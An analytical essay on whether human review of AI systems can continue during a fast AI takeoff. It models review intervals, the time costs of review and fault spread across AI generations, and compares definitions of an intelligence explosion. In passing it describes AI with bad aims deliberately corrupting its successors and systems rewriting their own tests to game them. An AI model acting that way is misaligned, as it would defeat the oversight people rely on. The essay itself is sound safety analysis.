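# Whether humans can stay in the loop during a fast AI takeoff, and how their oversight might fade gradually

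## What a fast takeoff is and what it means for people to be in the loop

An AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. A fast takeoff takes months or less. In most accounts of how one could happen, AI systems do a growing share of the work of building better AI systems. The people who do that work now might keep a say over each new system, lose it at a single moment, or lose it gradually as they check less and less.

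Suppose a laboratory's AI designs its own successors. At first, staff examine every new generation before work on the next one begins. Later they examine every fourth generation, and then every sixteenth, though nobody has switched off a safeguard. One could say the laboratory lost control at the first skipped review, when a system that nobody had examined built another. One could also say it still has control, because the staff can stop everything at the next review. A third view is that control depends on whether the staff still understand what they see when they examine the sixteenth generation. These views rest on different ideas of what being in the loop means, so it helps to know what the loop consists of.

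### How a new AI system comes about

*When AI builds itself*, a 2026 essay by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes two broad kinds of work that go into building a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time). Engineers write code, set up the computing infrastructure and monitor training. Researchers decide which experiments to run, interpret the results and choose what to try next.

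AI development typically starts when somebody proposes a change, such as a different mix of training data. Somebody then writes the code and tries the change on a small model, where a mistake wastes less time and computing power. Changes that work go into the full training run, which adjusts the model's internal numbers to fit an enormous body of data. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) note in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that such a run can take three months or more. The developers then train the model further on narrower tasks and evaluate it, testing what it can do and how it behaves. Finally, the company decides whether to deploy the system. This is often two decisions, because companies use a new system internally before they offer it to customers, and even a system used only internally can help to make the next one.

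People can act at all of these points. At the beginning, they judge what is worth trying. In the middle, they read proposed code changes before they enter the shared codebase. At the end, someone reads the test results and decides whether to approve the work. Anthropic says the human role is narrowing at every step, and that its engineers, who used to write the code, now mainly direct and review while Claude writes most of it.

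### From better tools to a takeoff

The argument that this cycle could run away goes back to British statistician I. J. Good's 1965 paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, the machine could design a better one, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Vernor Vinge's essay *Technological Singularity* quotes the passage, including Good's claim that people would never need to invent anything again, provided the machine is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control."

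The argument depends on repetition. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, describes one AI creating a second, which creates a third, with each better at AI research than the one before. This is usually called recursive self-improvement. Anthropic reserves the term for a system that can design and develop its successor with full autonomy, while Ord applies it to the whole range, from people doing almost all of the work to people doing none. Ord's broad sense is more useful for studying a gradual loss of oversight, because under Anthropic's definition people are already out of the loop. An intelligence explosion is, roughly, a dramatic speed-up of AI progress driven by AI's work on AI, though authors disagree about exactly what counts as one.

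One pass around the loop is a generation. Ord calls the time it takes the generation time, a term borrowed from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions. If the next system has to wait two weeks for a committee to meet, the generation time includes those two weeks. Generation times depend on which part of the process AI is improving. Ord's examples range from decades for a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology, to months for a better way of training models, to seconds for a better scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and instructions).

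That range makes "every fourth generation" less definite than it sounds. A laboratory could review every newly trained model and none of the hundreds of scaffold changes in between. Ord expects improvements to the scaffold alone to run out quickly if the underlying model stays the same, so skipping those changes may not matter much. But Ord also concedes that some of these loops have no clear generations, in which case a reviewer would first have to decide what to count as one.

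### Bostrom's three speeds and the crossover

Much of the vocabulary for the speed of a takeoff comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, defines a slow takeoff as one that lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one as months or years, and a fast one as minutes to days. The speed matters because it limits what anyone can do in response. A country could pass laws and train inspectors during a takeoff that lasted decades, but it would hardly have time to convene a meeting during one that lasted an afternoon. A three-month takeoff, which is fast by the looser usage above, would be moderate on Bostrom's scale.

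It is also unclear when a takeoff begins and ends. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, says the criteria for whether a takeoff has occurred are generally ambiguous. It cites an alternative from the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who would call a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. That is easier to measure, but it only describes economic growth, and two takeoffs with identical growth figures could differ completely in who made the decisions inside the laboratories.

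Bostrom's own reasoning starts from a simple ratio:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom expects effort to rise once AI reaches human level, at first because far more people and money go into the work. The system then reaches what Bostrom calls the crossover, the point past which further improvement is "mainly driven by the system's own actions." After that, each gain in the system's intelligence increases the effort going into further improvement, which makes the system smarter still.

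The reading guide uses Google to show how far an ordinary useful tool is from that point. Suppose Google makes its search engine ten percent faster to use. Its own staff spend perhaps 0.5 percent of their working hours searching the web, so they save 0.05 percent of their time, and the next improvement arrives 1.0005 times as fast as it otherwise would. This feedback is far too weak to notice. If Google's products did nearly everything its employees needed, a ten percent improvement across all of them might make the employees almost ten percent more productive, and the feedback would become noticeable.

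According to the guide, Bostrom's argument for a quick takeoff doesn't hold up as presented, and its most doubtful step is the assumption that rapid progress before the crossover either becomes explosive by itself or means the crossover is close. A comment beneath the guide adds that projects routinely attract more effort without growing large enough to rival the rest of the world as a source of useful inputs. This is a good objection to Bostrom's timetable, but it does less to undermine the concept of the crossover, which only requires that AI could one day do most of the work of improving AI.

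The crossover doesn't take into account whether AI development needs people's permission to continue. A laboratory could be past the crossover, with AI doing 95 percent of the work, and still require a committee of people to approve each generation before the next one starts. People would then still be in the loop in a sense that most of us would care about.

For the same reason, people may leave the loop suddenly even if AI's abilities rise gradually. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?*, describes an explosion as beginning at a discrete point, past which humanity could not regain control if it lost it. The article contrasts this with a view it attributes to Christiano, that AI will more likely become useful to researchers bit by bit, which could give people the opportunity to intervene. But they might not take it. For example, a company could watch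 its systems improve smoothly for two years and then end human review in a single day.

### Four human roles

"In the loop" covers at least four jobs: doing the work, choosing its direction, reviewing the results, and holding a veto. Suppose the laboratory wants its next model to make fewer mistakes on long tasks. Doing the work means writing the code and running the experiments. Choosing the direction means deciding to work on long tasks rather than on cost or speed. Reviewing the results means checking whether the finished system really makes fewer mistakes or has only learned to pass the test. Holding a veto means being able to stop the system from going into service or from building the next one.

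People can give AI more or less direction. Anthropic illustrates this with the tasks its employees receive as they gain experience. A newcomer might be asked to fix a broken export button. A more senior engineer has to find out why the network slows down under heavy load, and the most senior people ask what the team should build next quarter. AI can take over the first kind of task long before the last. The broadest question is what counts as an improvement. In Harvard Gazette's *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?*, the Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain describes recursive self-improvement as a parent system making a child that makes its own child, and raises the possibility that people might also ask each new AI to refine the definition of "better". After a few rounds, they would be reviewing systems against a standard they had not written.

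People might lose the four roles in the order given, with the veto going last, but that order isn't fixed. Two of Anthropic's possible futures fit that order. In one, AI development is largely automated while people still set research directions and judge results. In the other, AI systems build their successors and people shift most of their effort to oversight and verification. However, Anthropic already has an automated reviewer, a version of Claude, that reads proposed code changes before they can enter the codebase, so AI has taken on part of the reviewing while people still choose the goals.

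People can also lose a veto without anyone taking it away. Zittrain thinks there might be ways to reverse course even after AI systems begin to improve themselves, but that people might be unwilling to use them because cheap superintelligence would offer advances that are hard to turn down. A board with the legal right to stop a project has no effective veto if it would never use that right, or if it has no reviewers left to tell it when to.

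The laboratory in the opening example could therefore be said to have lost control at several different points, depending on what control means. If it means that people do most of the work, the laboratory may have lost control before anyone skipped a review. If it means that people can halt the process, the laboratory may still have control, but up to fifteen generations could go unexamined between one informed chance to halt it and the next.

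### Reviews that stop the work and reviews that don't

A blocking review must finish before work on the next generation starts, while a non-blocking review runs alongside that work. If a generation takes four weeks to build and one week to review, each generation takes five weeks with blocking reviews and four with non-blocking ones. But when a non-blocking review finds a fault, the next generation is already a week into construction. The staff can discard that week of work with little loss.

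If the building time shrinks to one day while the review still takes a week, the blocking laboratory spends seven days out of every eight waiting. The non-blocking laboratory never waits, but by the time its reviewers report a fault in one generation, seven more have followed, each built by the one before. Undoing the damage is then a much bigger decision, and the reviewers are reporting on a system no longer in use.

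Whether a check blocks work is separate from whether a person performs it. At Anthropic, a change cannot enter the codebase until an automated reviewer has checked it, and no human takes part in that check. Anthropic also says that human code review has become a bottleneck as the volume of code has grown, so at least some human review there must block work too.

### Reviews per generation and reviews per month

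The laboratory in the opening example may never have decided to go from reviewing every generation to every fourth and then every sixteenth. Suppose its rule was to hold one review on the first of each month. That rule covered every generation while a generation took a month, about one in four when a generation took a week, and one in sixteen when a generation took just under two days. The reviews were still monthly, but the review interval, the number of generations between two human reviews, had grown sixteenfold.

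A laboratory that instead reviewed every fourth generation would start with one review every four months and end with four a month, and it would need enough staff to do them.

The interval between reviews matters because improvements compound. If each generation is 10 percent better than the last, reviewers who see every fourth generation meet a system about 46 percent better than the one they last examined. If they see every sixteenth, it is about 4.6 times as good. The 10 percent figure is only illustrative because, as Ord points out, there is no agreed scale for intelligence. Ord thinks the dangers might justify restrictions such as a monthly limit on capability gains and compulsory pauses whenever a system reaches a set level of capability. The monthly limit would cap how much can change between reviews held on fixed dates, however short the generations become. The pauses would come more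 often as progress speeds up, when people most need them, but they depend on somebody noticing that the system has reached the set level.

### Why people might leave

People can drop out of the loop without anyone intending it. A week-long review is tolerable when the rest of the work takes three months, but seems absurd when it takes a day. Good reviewers are scarce and expensive, and so are the computers that sit idle until they finish. A competitor that skips reviews gets ahead, or managers fear that it will, and each skipped review that does no visible harm makes the next one easier to skip. People can also lose their understanding of the work. Those who no longer write the code or design the experiments get out of practice, and Chan and colleagues warn that they could lose both the opportunities and the expertise they need to find and fix problems. Reviews might then continue on schedule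 while the reviewers approve work they can no longer follow.

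## Growth models: what human review costs in time, and what skipping it costs in missed faults

When machines get faster and people don't, the people take up a growing share of the time. Amdahl's law, which the computer architect Gene Amdahl presented in 1967, describes how much a whole job gains when only part of it speeds up:

Overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time taken by the part that gets faster, and s is how many times as fast that part becomes. Suppose a new generation of AI takes ten weeks, with nine spent on coding, experiments and training, and one on a human check. If AI does the nine weeks of work ten times as fast, the generation takes 1.9 weeks, so the whole process is about 5.3 times as fast. If AI does that work a hundred times as fast, the generation takes 1.09 weeks, and the whole process is about 9.2 times as fast. However fast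 the AI becomes, the check still takes a week, so the whole process can't become more than ten times as fast. Near that limit, the check takes up nearly all of the time, compared with a tenth originally. Anthropic cites the law when it describes human code review as a bottleneck.

Amdahl's law assumes a human part that never shrinks, which is often too strict. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, treats AI research as a large set of tasks, some of which only people can do. As AI takes over tasks, people move to the ones that remain, and extra work on the automated tasks partly makes up for a shortage on the human ones. Even so, research output has a ceiling, however much computing power the AI has:

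Ceiling = L × (1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))

L is what people could produce alone, α is the share of tasks AI can do, and σ, between 0 and 1, measures how easily one task substitutes for another. If AI can do 90 percent of the tasks and no task can substitute for another (σ = 0), the ceiling is ten times what people could produce alone, the same limit as in the ten-week example. With the value Tadepalli uses, σ = 0.61, the ceiling rises to about 370 times what people could produce alone.

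In this model, progress can explode even if people always do some of the research, provided that AI gets more efficient and the share of tasks only humans can do shrinks fast enough. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) add in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that people might also keep doing work that AI could do, for example because of regulation. Compulsory human review would be one such case.

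But a review, unlike Tadepalli's tasks, imposes a fixed delay. Adding people to a task produces more of it, whereas a review that takes four weeks of reading, testing and argument holds up the next generation for four weeks. Only a growth model that tracks how long each generation takes can show the effect of that delay.

### The standard growth equation

Ord starts from an equation that economists often use for processes that feed on themselves:

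Rate of change of A = b × A^q

A is capability, b is a constant, and the exponent q measures how strongly current capability speeds up further progress. (Ord calls this exponent r, but r more often means the returns to research effort, which is a different number.) If q is 1, growth is exponential, so the percentage growth rate is constant. If q is between 0 and 1, A's growth still accelerates, but its percentage growth rate falls.

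If q is above 1, A's percentage growth rate rises as A grows. If q = 2 and A first doubles in six months, it doubles again in three months, then in six weeks, and passes every finite level within a year. Ord calls this singular growth. As far as Ord knows, nobody in the field expects a real system to reach infinity. The claim is only that such a curve might closely fit part of a system's growth before a different pattern takes over.

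The exponent has a basis in a standard economic model of innovation, where progress depends on the amount of research labour raised to a power λ and on existing technology raised to the power 1 − β. λ is at most 1 because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work, and β is above zero because ideas get harder to find. With a fixed number of human researchers, growth therefore stays below exponential.

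If AI does the research, though, labour is computing power multiplied by the AI's efficiency. Efficiency is also the technology that the research improves, so it enters the equation twice, and the exponent becomes 1 + λ − β. That is above 1 whenever the returns to research effort, λ/β, are above 1. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* uses a simple economic model of technological progress to examine whether automated research would cause such growth.

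Ord points out that this is strictly a model of a labour explosion, because A measures how much research AI can do with its computers, not how intelligent it is.

Growth can also be super-exponential, meaning that its percentage rate keeps rising, without reaching infinity in a finite time. For example, if capability A grows at a rate proportional to A × log(A), it grows as an exponential of an exponential. Such cases are rare in continuous equations like these, but common once the model includes generations.

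### Why generations matter

The equation above treats improvement as continuous, but a laboratory's AI can't benefit from a better successor until that successor exists. Ord compares this to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker. If they are 30 metres apart, the volume rises in steps of about a tenth of a second, which are too short to matter, whereas the steps in AI development can last months.

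Suppose each generation adds the square of current capability, starting from 1. Capability goes from 1 to 2, then 6, 42 and 1,806, and it passes three million in the fifth generation. If the same rule is applied continuously, capability reaches infinity within the time of a single generation. If it is applied in separate steps that each take a week, capability becomes enormous but is still finite on any given date.

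For singular growth, infinitely many generations must fit into a finite time. Ord borrows an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, in which AI researchers double the speed of computers and so double their own speed. The first doubling takes two years, the second one year, the third six months, and the whole infinite series takes four years. However, shrinking generations alone aren't enough. If the first takes a year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year, and so on, the total eventually passes any limit.

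Ord's theorem gives two conditions for singular growth:

- The generation times add up to a finite total.
- Capability grows without bound over the generations.

Singular growth happens if and only if the generation times have a finite total and capability has no upper bound. If the times have no finite total, only finitely many generations can happen before any given date, and each adds a finite amount, so capability is still finite on that date. If capability has an upper bound, even infinitely many generations can't take it past that bound. If both conditions hold, capability passes every level before the total time is up.

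Ord calls the first of these the Zeno condition, after Zeno's paradoxes, which involve infinitely many steps in a finite time. Growth is singular only if both conditions hold, however easily one of them is met. If the nth generation takes 1/n of a year, growth isn't singular even if each generation multiplies capability by two to the power of its current level. But growth is singular if the nth generation takes 1/n^1.01 of a year, which is barely shorter, even if that generation adds only 1/n to capability.

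This makes doubling times a poor guide. Capability can double faster and faster while generation times stay the same, because each generation brings a larger gain. Growth of 10 percent one month, 20 percent the next and 30 percent the month after is super-exponential, but it doesn't indicate singular growth. Ord therefore suggests that governments might require frontier labs to report their generation times.

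### From human speed to machine speed

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero, because each kind of improvement probably needs some minimum amount of time. Chan and colleagues make a similar point about training: long runs could limit the pace even if the gap in capability between generations grows. If each generation also brings a constant percentage gain, Ord expects four phases, numbered from zero:

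- In phase 0, people do the research and capability grows exponentially at human speed.
- In phase 1, AI does more of the work and generation times fall, so the growth rate rises. This is the super-exponential phase.
- In phase 2, generation times have reached their minimum, and capability grows exponentially at machine speed.
- In phase 3, capability approaches a ceiling and growth levels off.

Human oversight would fade mostly in phase 1. Whether people still require a review in phase 2 affects how fast that phase goes, because the compulsory wait is part of the minimum generation time.

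*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) reaches much the same result for delays with a separate model, which uses a reproduction number like the one for epidemics. This number measures how much each gain in AI helps later research relative to how quickly further progress gets harder. When it is above 1, small gains grow from one development cycle to the next. But however much research the laboratory does, their growth rate can't exceed the natural logarithm of the reproduction number, divided by the delay before an improvement feeds back into research. With a reproduction number of 2 and a delay of five weeks, for example, a small gain can double at most once every five weeks.

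Takeoff can be very fast even with a delay. In the fastest of Burtsev's scenarios, the delay stays at half a year, yet AI goes from roughly human level to far above it in 0.45 years, compared with 72 years when AI doesn't help with research. Burtsev chose the numbers to illustrate the mechanism, not as a forecast.

### The cost of review in time

Ord's paper doesn't work out how much time a schedule of human reviews would take, but this is easy to calculate from the generation time. There seems to be little earlier work to compare the results with. EleutherAI's *Dynamical Models of AI Governability* models what the group calls the oversight race, and the group knew of no earlier quantitative treatment. The calculations below are new, and neither Ord nor the other researchers named here are responsible for them.

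Suppose the machines need a time m to produce a generation. A blocking review takes a time R and comes after every k generations. Each generation then takes, on average:

Average generation time = m + R/k

With a four-week review, the averages are:

| Human review | Machines need one week | Machines need one day |
|---|---|---|
| Every generation | 5 weeks | 29 days |
| Every fourth generation | 2 weeks | 8 days |
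| Every sixteenth generation | 1.25 weeks | 2.75 days |
| Never | 1 week | 1 day |

When the machines need a week per generation, most of the time saved comes from the first cut in reviews. Reviewing every fourth generation instead of every one saves three weeks per generation. Reviewing every sixteenth saves about five more days, and abolishing review saves less than two days beyond that. A laboratory that reviews every sixteenth generation completes about 42 generations in a year, while a rival with no reviews completes 52, putting the rival about ten weeks ahead. That lead might be enough to tempt a company in a close race, but it is a small gain for giving up human review entirely.

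As the machines speed up, waiting for review takes up a larger share of the time. When they need only a day per generation, the laboratory that reviews every sixteenth generation spends almost two thirds of its time waiting, and its rival, which skips review, is 2.75 times as fast. To cut the waiting back to a fifth of its time, the laboratory would have to review only every 112th generation.

In calendar terms the schedule is unchanged, with one four-week review after every sixteen weeks of machine work, so reviews take the same share of the laboratory's time. But the review interval is seven times as long.

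### Four paths

Four schedules cover most of the ways in which human review might continue or fade:

- Path A: people review every generation.
- Path B: people review every sixteenth generation.
- Path C: the interval doubles each time, so that the first review comes after one generation, the next after two more, then four, then eight.
- Path D: reviews end.

Suppose first that each generation is 10 percent better than the last, and that the machines always need a week. On paths A, B and D, growth is exponential, and the paths differ only in speed. On path C, it speeds up:

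| Generations before the review | Time including the review | Average growth per week |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 weeks | 1.9% |
| 2 | 6 weeks | 3.2% |
| 4 | 8 weeks | 4.9% |
| 8 | 12 weeks | 6.6% |
| 16 | 20 weeks | 7.9% |

As the gaps between reviews lengthen, the growth rate keeps rising towards 10 percent a week, the rate without review. This produces a super-exponential phase with the shape of Ord's phase 1, even though neither the machines nor the gain per generation has changed. Someone who saw only the growth figures might conclude that the AI was getting better at research, when people were actually checking it less.

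If the machines also speed up, so that each generation takes half as long as the last, all the machine work on path C fits into two weeks, however many generations there are. Each review still takes four weeks. The number of generations then roughly doubles every four weeks. Capability reaches about 19 times its starting level after five reviews, 405 times after six and, before week 30, 180,000 times after seven. No real system is likely to keep this up, but the example shows how explosive growth can be on path C.

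Even this growth isn't singular, because infinitely many generations would include infinitely many four-week reviews, which can't fit into a finite time. The same is true of any schedule on which blocking reviews of fixed length never stop, however rare they become. Of the four paths, only D can lead to singular growth, and only if the machines' own generation times add up to a finite total.

This argument depends on the fixed length of each review. If reviews took four weeks, then two, then one, and kept halving, they would take eight weeks in total and the Zeno condition could hold. But people can't review anything in a millionth of a second, so any human step must have some minimum length.

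But the result guarantees little. An official who pressed a button once every thousand generations, without reading anything, would rule out singular growth just as surely as a careful committee. Growth that isn't singular can also be far too fast for people to manage. Ord notes that AI could make research ten times as fast without changing the shape of the curve, and a decade's progress would then arrive every year.

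A respectable argument for path C is that more reliable systems need less checking. Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, models people who check an AI's work often enough to keep the chance of no errors between checks at 80 percent or more. If each step succeeds 99 percent of the time, they can wait 22 steps between checks. At 99.9 percent, they can wait 223. Liang emphasises how much engineering each extra nine of reliability takes, but each one also lengthens the interval about tenfold, which seems worth the effort.

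If each step is a generation of AI, a laboratory whose systems became steadily more reliable could justify ever longer intervals between reviews. But it can't tell 99 percent reliability from 99.9 percent without examining hundreds of generations, and it examines fewer as the intervals grow. It would also need the next generations to be as reliable as the ones it has already checked.

### When work continues during the review

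A non-blocking review adds nothing to the generation time, so it doesn't limit growth. But if the review takes time R and the machines take time m per generation, they produce R/m further generations before the review ends. During a four-week review, they produce four generations if each takes a week, 28 if each takes a day, and 672 if each takes an hour. If each generation is 10 percent better than the last, the newest system after 28 generations is about 14 times as good as the one the reviewers have just finished examining.

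Non-blocking reviews also take a lot of staff. If the machines produce a generation every day and each review takes 28 days, a laboratory would need 28 teams working at once to review every generation. It would also need a way to restore earlier versions. *SAHOO* (2026), which presents a framework for keeping self-improving systems aligned, recommends saving the system at every cycle for this purpose. Restoring a version from 28 generations ago is technically no harder than restoring yesterday's, but the laboratory loses far more progress, so it has a stronger motive to decide that a fault isn't serious.

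### The cost of skipping review in faults

A fault in one generation can pass to the next, because each system helps to build its successor. Ord warns that an AI with bad aims could deliberately corrupt all the systems after it. Anthropic says the rare misaligned behaviour of today's models might compound over generations until people lose control.

Suppose a fault appears in some generation and every successor inherits it until a review catches it. The reviewers examine the latest system, and each review has the same chance, c, of catching the fault. When they catch it, the laboratory removes it. The expected number of faulty generations is then:

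Expected faulty generations = (k + 1)/2 + k(1 − c)/c

The first term is the average number of generations that have a fault by the time of its first review. If reviews come every four generations, that number is equally likely to be one, two, three or four, counting the generation under review, so the average is 2.5. The second term covers reviews in which the reviewers miss the fault. Each miss adds another k generations, and the reviewers miss a fault (1 − c)/c times on average before they catch it. If they catch half of all faults at each review, they miss each fault once on average.

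| Reviews every | Reviewers catch 90% | Reviewers catch 50% | Reviewers catch 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| generation | 1.1 | 2 | 10 |
| 4 generations | 2.9 | 6.5 | 38.5 |
| 16 generations | 10.3 | 24.5 | 152.5 |

If each generation takes one week and reviewers have a 50 percent chance of catching a fault, a laboratory that switches from path A to path B moves four times as fast but has about twelve times as many faulty generations per fault. The table also suggests that good reviewers matter as much as frequent reviews. Reviewers who examine every sixteenth generation and catch 90 percent of faults do about as well as those who examine every generation and catch 10 percent.

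*SAHOO* proposes something like Path B, recommending that people review the system's logs every 10 to 20 improvement cycles, in addition to automatic stopping rules and a way for people to halt the process from outside. If each review caught half of the faults present, and nothing else caught any, a fault would last between 15.5 and 30.5 cycles on average. The stopping rules are meant to shorten that time.

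On path C, the number of generations between human reviews doubles each time, so a fault that slips through one review has twice as many generations to spread before the next. If each review catches half of the remaining faults, the chance that a fault survives halves with each review while the number of generations it then affects doubles. Each further review therefore adds the same amount to the expected number of generations affected. Most faults would still end early, but a few would last so long that this average is infinite. To keep it finite, reviewers must catch more than half of the faults at each review. On path D, human review never catches the fault.

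Non-blocking reviews add another R/m faulty generations, the ones produced before the verdict. With one-day generations, four-week reviews and a 50 percent chance of catching a fault, a laboratory that reviews every generation without stopping work has 30 faulty generations per fault. A laboratory that reviews only every sixteenth generation, but stops work during each review, has 24.5. So a rule that people must review every generation can protect less than a rule that requires far fewer reviews, if only the second rule stops work during reviews.

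The damage can also be counted in days. With blocking reviews and one-day generations, a fault lasts 58 days on path A and about 80 on path B, a much smaller difference than 2 generations against 24.5. The count in days matters more for a fault that does harm every day, such as a security hole, while the count in generations matters more for one that affects how each system designs the next.

### What would change the results

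The formula assumes that reviewers are equally good at every review, but they might get worse as intervals grow because the system will have changed more since their last review. If reviewers at sixteen-generation intervals caught a quarter of faults instead of half, the expected number of faulty generations would rise from 24.5 to 56.5. The formula also assumes that missing a fault once doesn't make reviewers more likely to miss it again, but they may keep missing it for the same reason. If even one fault in a hundred is undetectable to reviewers, it stays in the system permanently, and the expected number of faulty generations becomes infinite on every path.

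A review of sixteen generations would also probably take longer than a review of one. In Liang's model, checking effort grows in proportion to the amount of work to check. Suppose one week of the four-week review is a fixed cost and the other three are needed for each generation reviewed. With one-week generations, the average generation time is 5 weeks if people review every generation, 4.25 if they review every fourth and about 4.1 if they review every sixteenth. Spacing out the reviews then saves less than a week per generation. To get the savings in the earlier table, reviewers would have to skim, or look only at the latest system and ignore how it came about, and they would probably miss more faults either way.

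The amount of work could become very large. Frontier AI developers employ thousands of people, but Chan and colleagues estimate that one developer's computers could support an AI workforce equivalent to at least millions of top human researchers, if running costs are similar to today's.

Better tools could help with both problems. Liang expects people to have much less to check when a machine can test whether the work is correct, as with a mathematical proof or a program that comes with good tests. If AI help cut the review from four weeks to one, a laboratory with one-week generations could review every generation and spend only two weeks on each. That is as fast as reviewing every fourth generation without help, and it leaves 2 faulty generations per fault instead of 6.5. Faster reviews are a better way to save time than less frequent ones, provided they are equally thorough.

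AI might also catch faults that people miss. In a retrospective analysis, Anthropic found that its automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai website. If AI likewise caught a third of the faults that human reviewers missed, the chance of catching a fault would rise from 50 to 67 percent, and path B would have 16.5 faulty generations per fault instead of 24.5. But bugs in a website are much easier to catch than flaws in an AI's aims. An AI reviewer that resembles the AI under review may also share its flaws, which would make the second check less useful than this calculation assumes.

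Finally, the calculations depend on whether changes to the scaffold count as generations. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) points out that a system can gain new abilities when someone, or the system itself, rewrites its scaffold between two assessments, with no training run to prompt a new review. A system that can rewrite its own tests might also learn to game them without improving. If the scaffold changes fifty times between one model and the next, and those changes can introduce faults, a laboratory that seems to be on path A has a real review interval closer to fifty generations.

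## Whether a takeoff with people still in it counts as an intelligence explosion

A laboratory on path B, where people review every sixteenth generation, could make years of progress in months while its staff keep a working veto. Some researchers would call that an intelligence explosion and others wouldn't, because the term bundles three criteria that can come apart:

- Speed: years of AI progress happen in months.
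- Feedback: each gain makes the next one come sooner.
- Autonomy: the process no longer needs people.

Good's ultraintelligent machine met all three criteria at once, so nobody had to choose between them. If people leave the loop gradually, AI development could meet the speed criterion years before it meets the autonomy criterion.

### What the main definitions require

Chan and colleagues define an explosion mainly by speed, as an AI-driven acceleration "compressing advances that would otherwise take years into months or less". They add in a note that if software alone drives the explosion, AI must be able to keep progress accelerating without more outside inputs such as human labour. This excludes a speed-up that depends on hiring more and more people, but allows one in which the same people stay. A laboratory that paused work for each review could keep a single team of reviewers throughout.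 One that reviewed every generation without pausing would need more teams as generations got shorter, so on a strict reading it might not qualify. Chan and colleagues list the loss of human oversight as a separate risk, not as part of the definition.

In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) require a feedback loop in which AI improves AI and progress becomes "very fast". They set no threshold for speed because they consider any choice "ultimately fairly arbitrary". Progress doesn't have to keep accelerating, so they would still call it an explosion if replacing people with AI made progress much faster and it then stayed at the new pace. Forethought's report on automated AI research uses a stricter definition, which requires "very rapid and accelerating" progress that ends in significantly superhuman AI. Tom Davidson co-wrote both works, so the differences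 probably reflect what each was written to analyse more than any disagreement about the future.

Under an older definition, from Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), an intelligence explosion occurs when human-level AI leads "fairly rapidly" to systems far more capable than humanity as a whole. The definition does not specify who does the work along the way.

In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) gave the 25 researchers they interviewed a definition that explicitly includes autonomy. Each AI develops a more advanced one "faster and better than the last time", until the process "no longer requires human intervention". They describe the result as exponential growth, though growth would strictly be faster than exponential if each round brought at least the same percentage gain in less time.

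Hastings-Woodhouse's account also requires a "discrete point" and a "point of no return", neither of which follows from speed or feedback. The same article reports a much looser definition from AI Impacts' 2023 survey of machine-learning researchers, in which AI automates most research and development, and the feedback makes technological progress more than ten times as fast within five years. Of those who answered, 53 percent thought this at least 50 percent likely. People could still do some of the research and development under this definition, since AI only has to automate most of it.

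Ord uses the term "recursive self-improvement" broadly, which avoids much of the difficulty. His usage leaves open what role humans play, and it includes cases where the gains soon fizzle out or where progress only runs at some multiple of its old speed. The term then names a process that can, but need not, result in an explosion.

### How the four paths compare

The table compares the four review schedules from the growth models against the three criteria. Suppose, as before, that each generation is 10 percent better than the last, the machines need a week to build it, and a blocking review takes four weeks. Suppose also that people working without AI used to need half a year for an improvement of the same size. The feedback column shows how much faster generations could still arrive if better AI cut the machines' build time towards zero.

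| Path | Speed, compared with people alone | Feedback | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: review every generation | 5 times (disputed) | At most 1.25 times faster again (disputed) | Not in practice (disputed) |
| B: review every sixteenth | 21 times (yes) | At most 5 times faster again (disputed) | Between reviews (disputed) |
| C: interval keeps doubling | Rises from 5 towards 26 times (yes, in time) | No fixed limit (disputed) | For longer and longer (disputed) |
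| D: no reviews | 26 times (yes) | No limit set by reviews (yes) | Usually (disputed) |

Path A is the only path whose speed might not qualify. It delivers two years of progress in under five months, which fits Chan and colleagues' wording but falls short of the survey's tenfold threshold. If people alone had needed a year per generation, path A would be more than ten times as fast and would meet both criteria. Whether the same laboratory counts as undergoing an intelligence explosion can therefore depend on how slow people were before.

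It is doubtful that path A involves feedback, because the generation time can fall only from five weeks to four, however good the AI becomes. On path B, the average can fall from one and a quarter weeks to a quarter of a week. Unless the gain per generation also grows, both paths settle at a constant growth rate, so whether they count as intelligence explosions depends on whether acceleration has to last. On path C, if the machines always need a week, the growth rate rises only because people check less often, which is hardly AI speeding up its own progress.

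Autonomy is the hardest criterion to apply, because people may still be involved in a process that could run without them. On path A, nothing proceeds without human approval. But if only a company rule requires that approval, the AI may already be able to do all the work, and the company could move to path D overnight. In a comment on *Double Cruxing the AI Foom debate*, a 2018 post by the pseudonymous writer agilecaveman, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argues that a project that could carry out a fast takeoff but chooses not to belongs with the fast takeoffs for practical purposes. That seems right for rivals and governments, who have to plan for the switch to path D, but it is less convincing for the reviewers, who can still refuse approval.

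On paths B and C, the AI works alone for months and then has to wait, so it is autonomous most of the time. Even on path D, the AI may not be autonomous, because staff who never review a finished system might still choose every experiment, and progress would stop without them. A laboratory on path D could therefore depend on people more than one on path A does.

If autonomy means that no people remain in the loop, only path D can count as an intelligence explosion. Most of the definitions above don't require that, and under them fast progress with people partly involved can also count.

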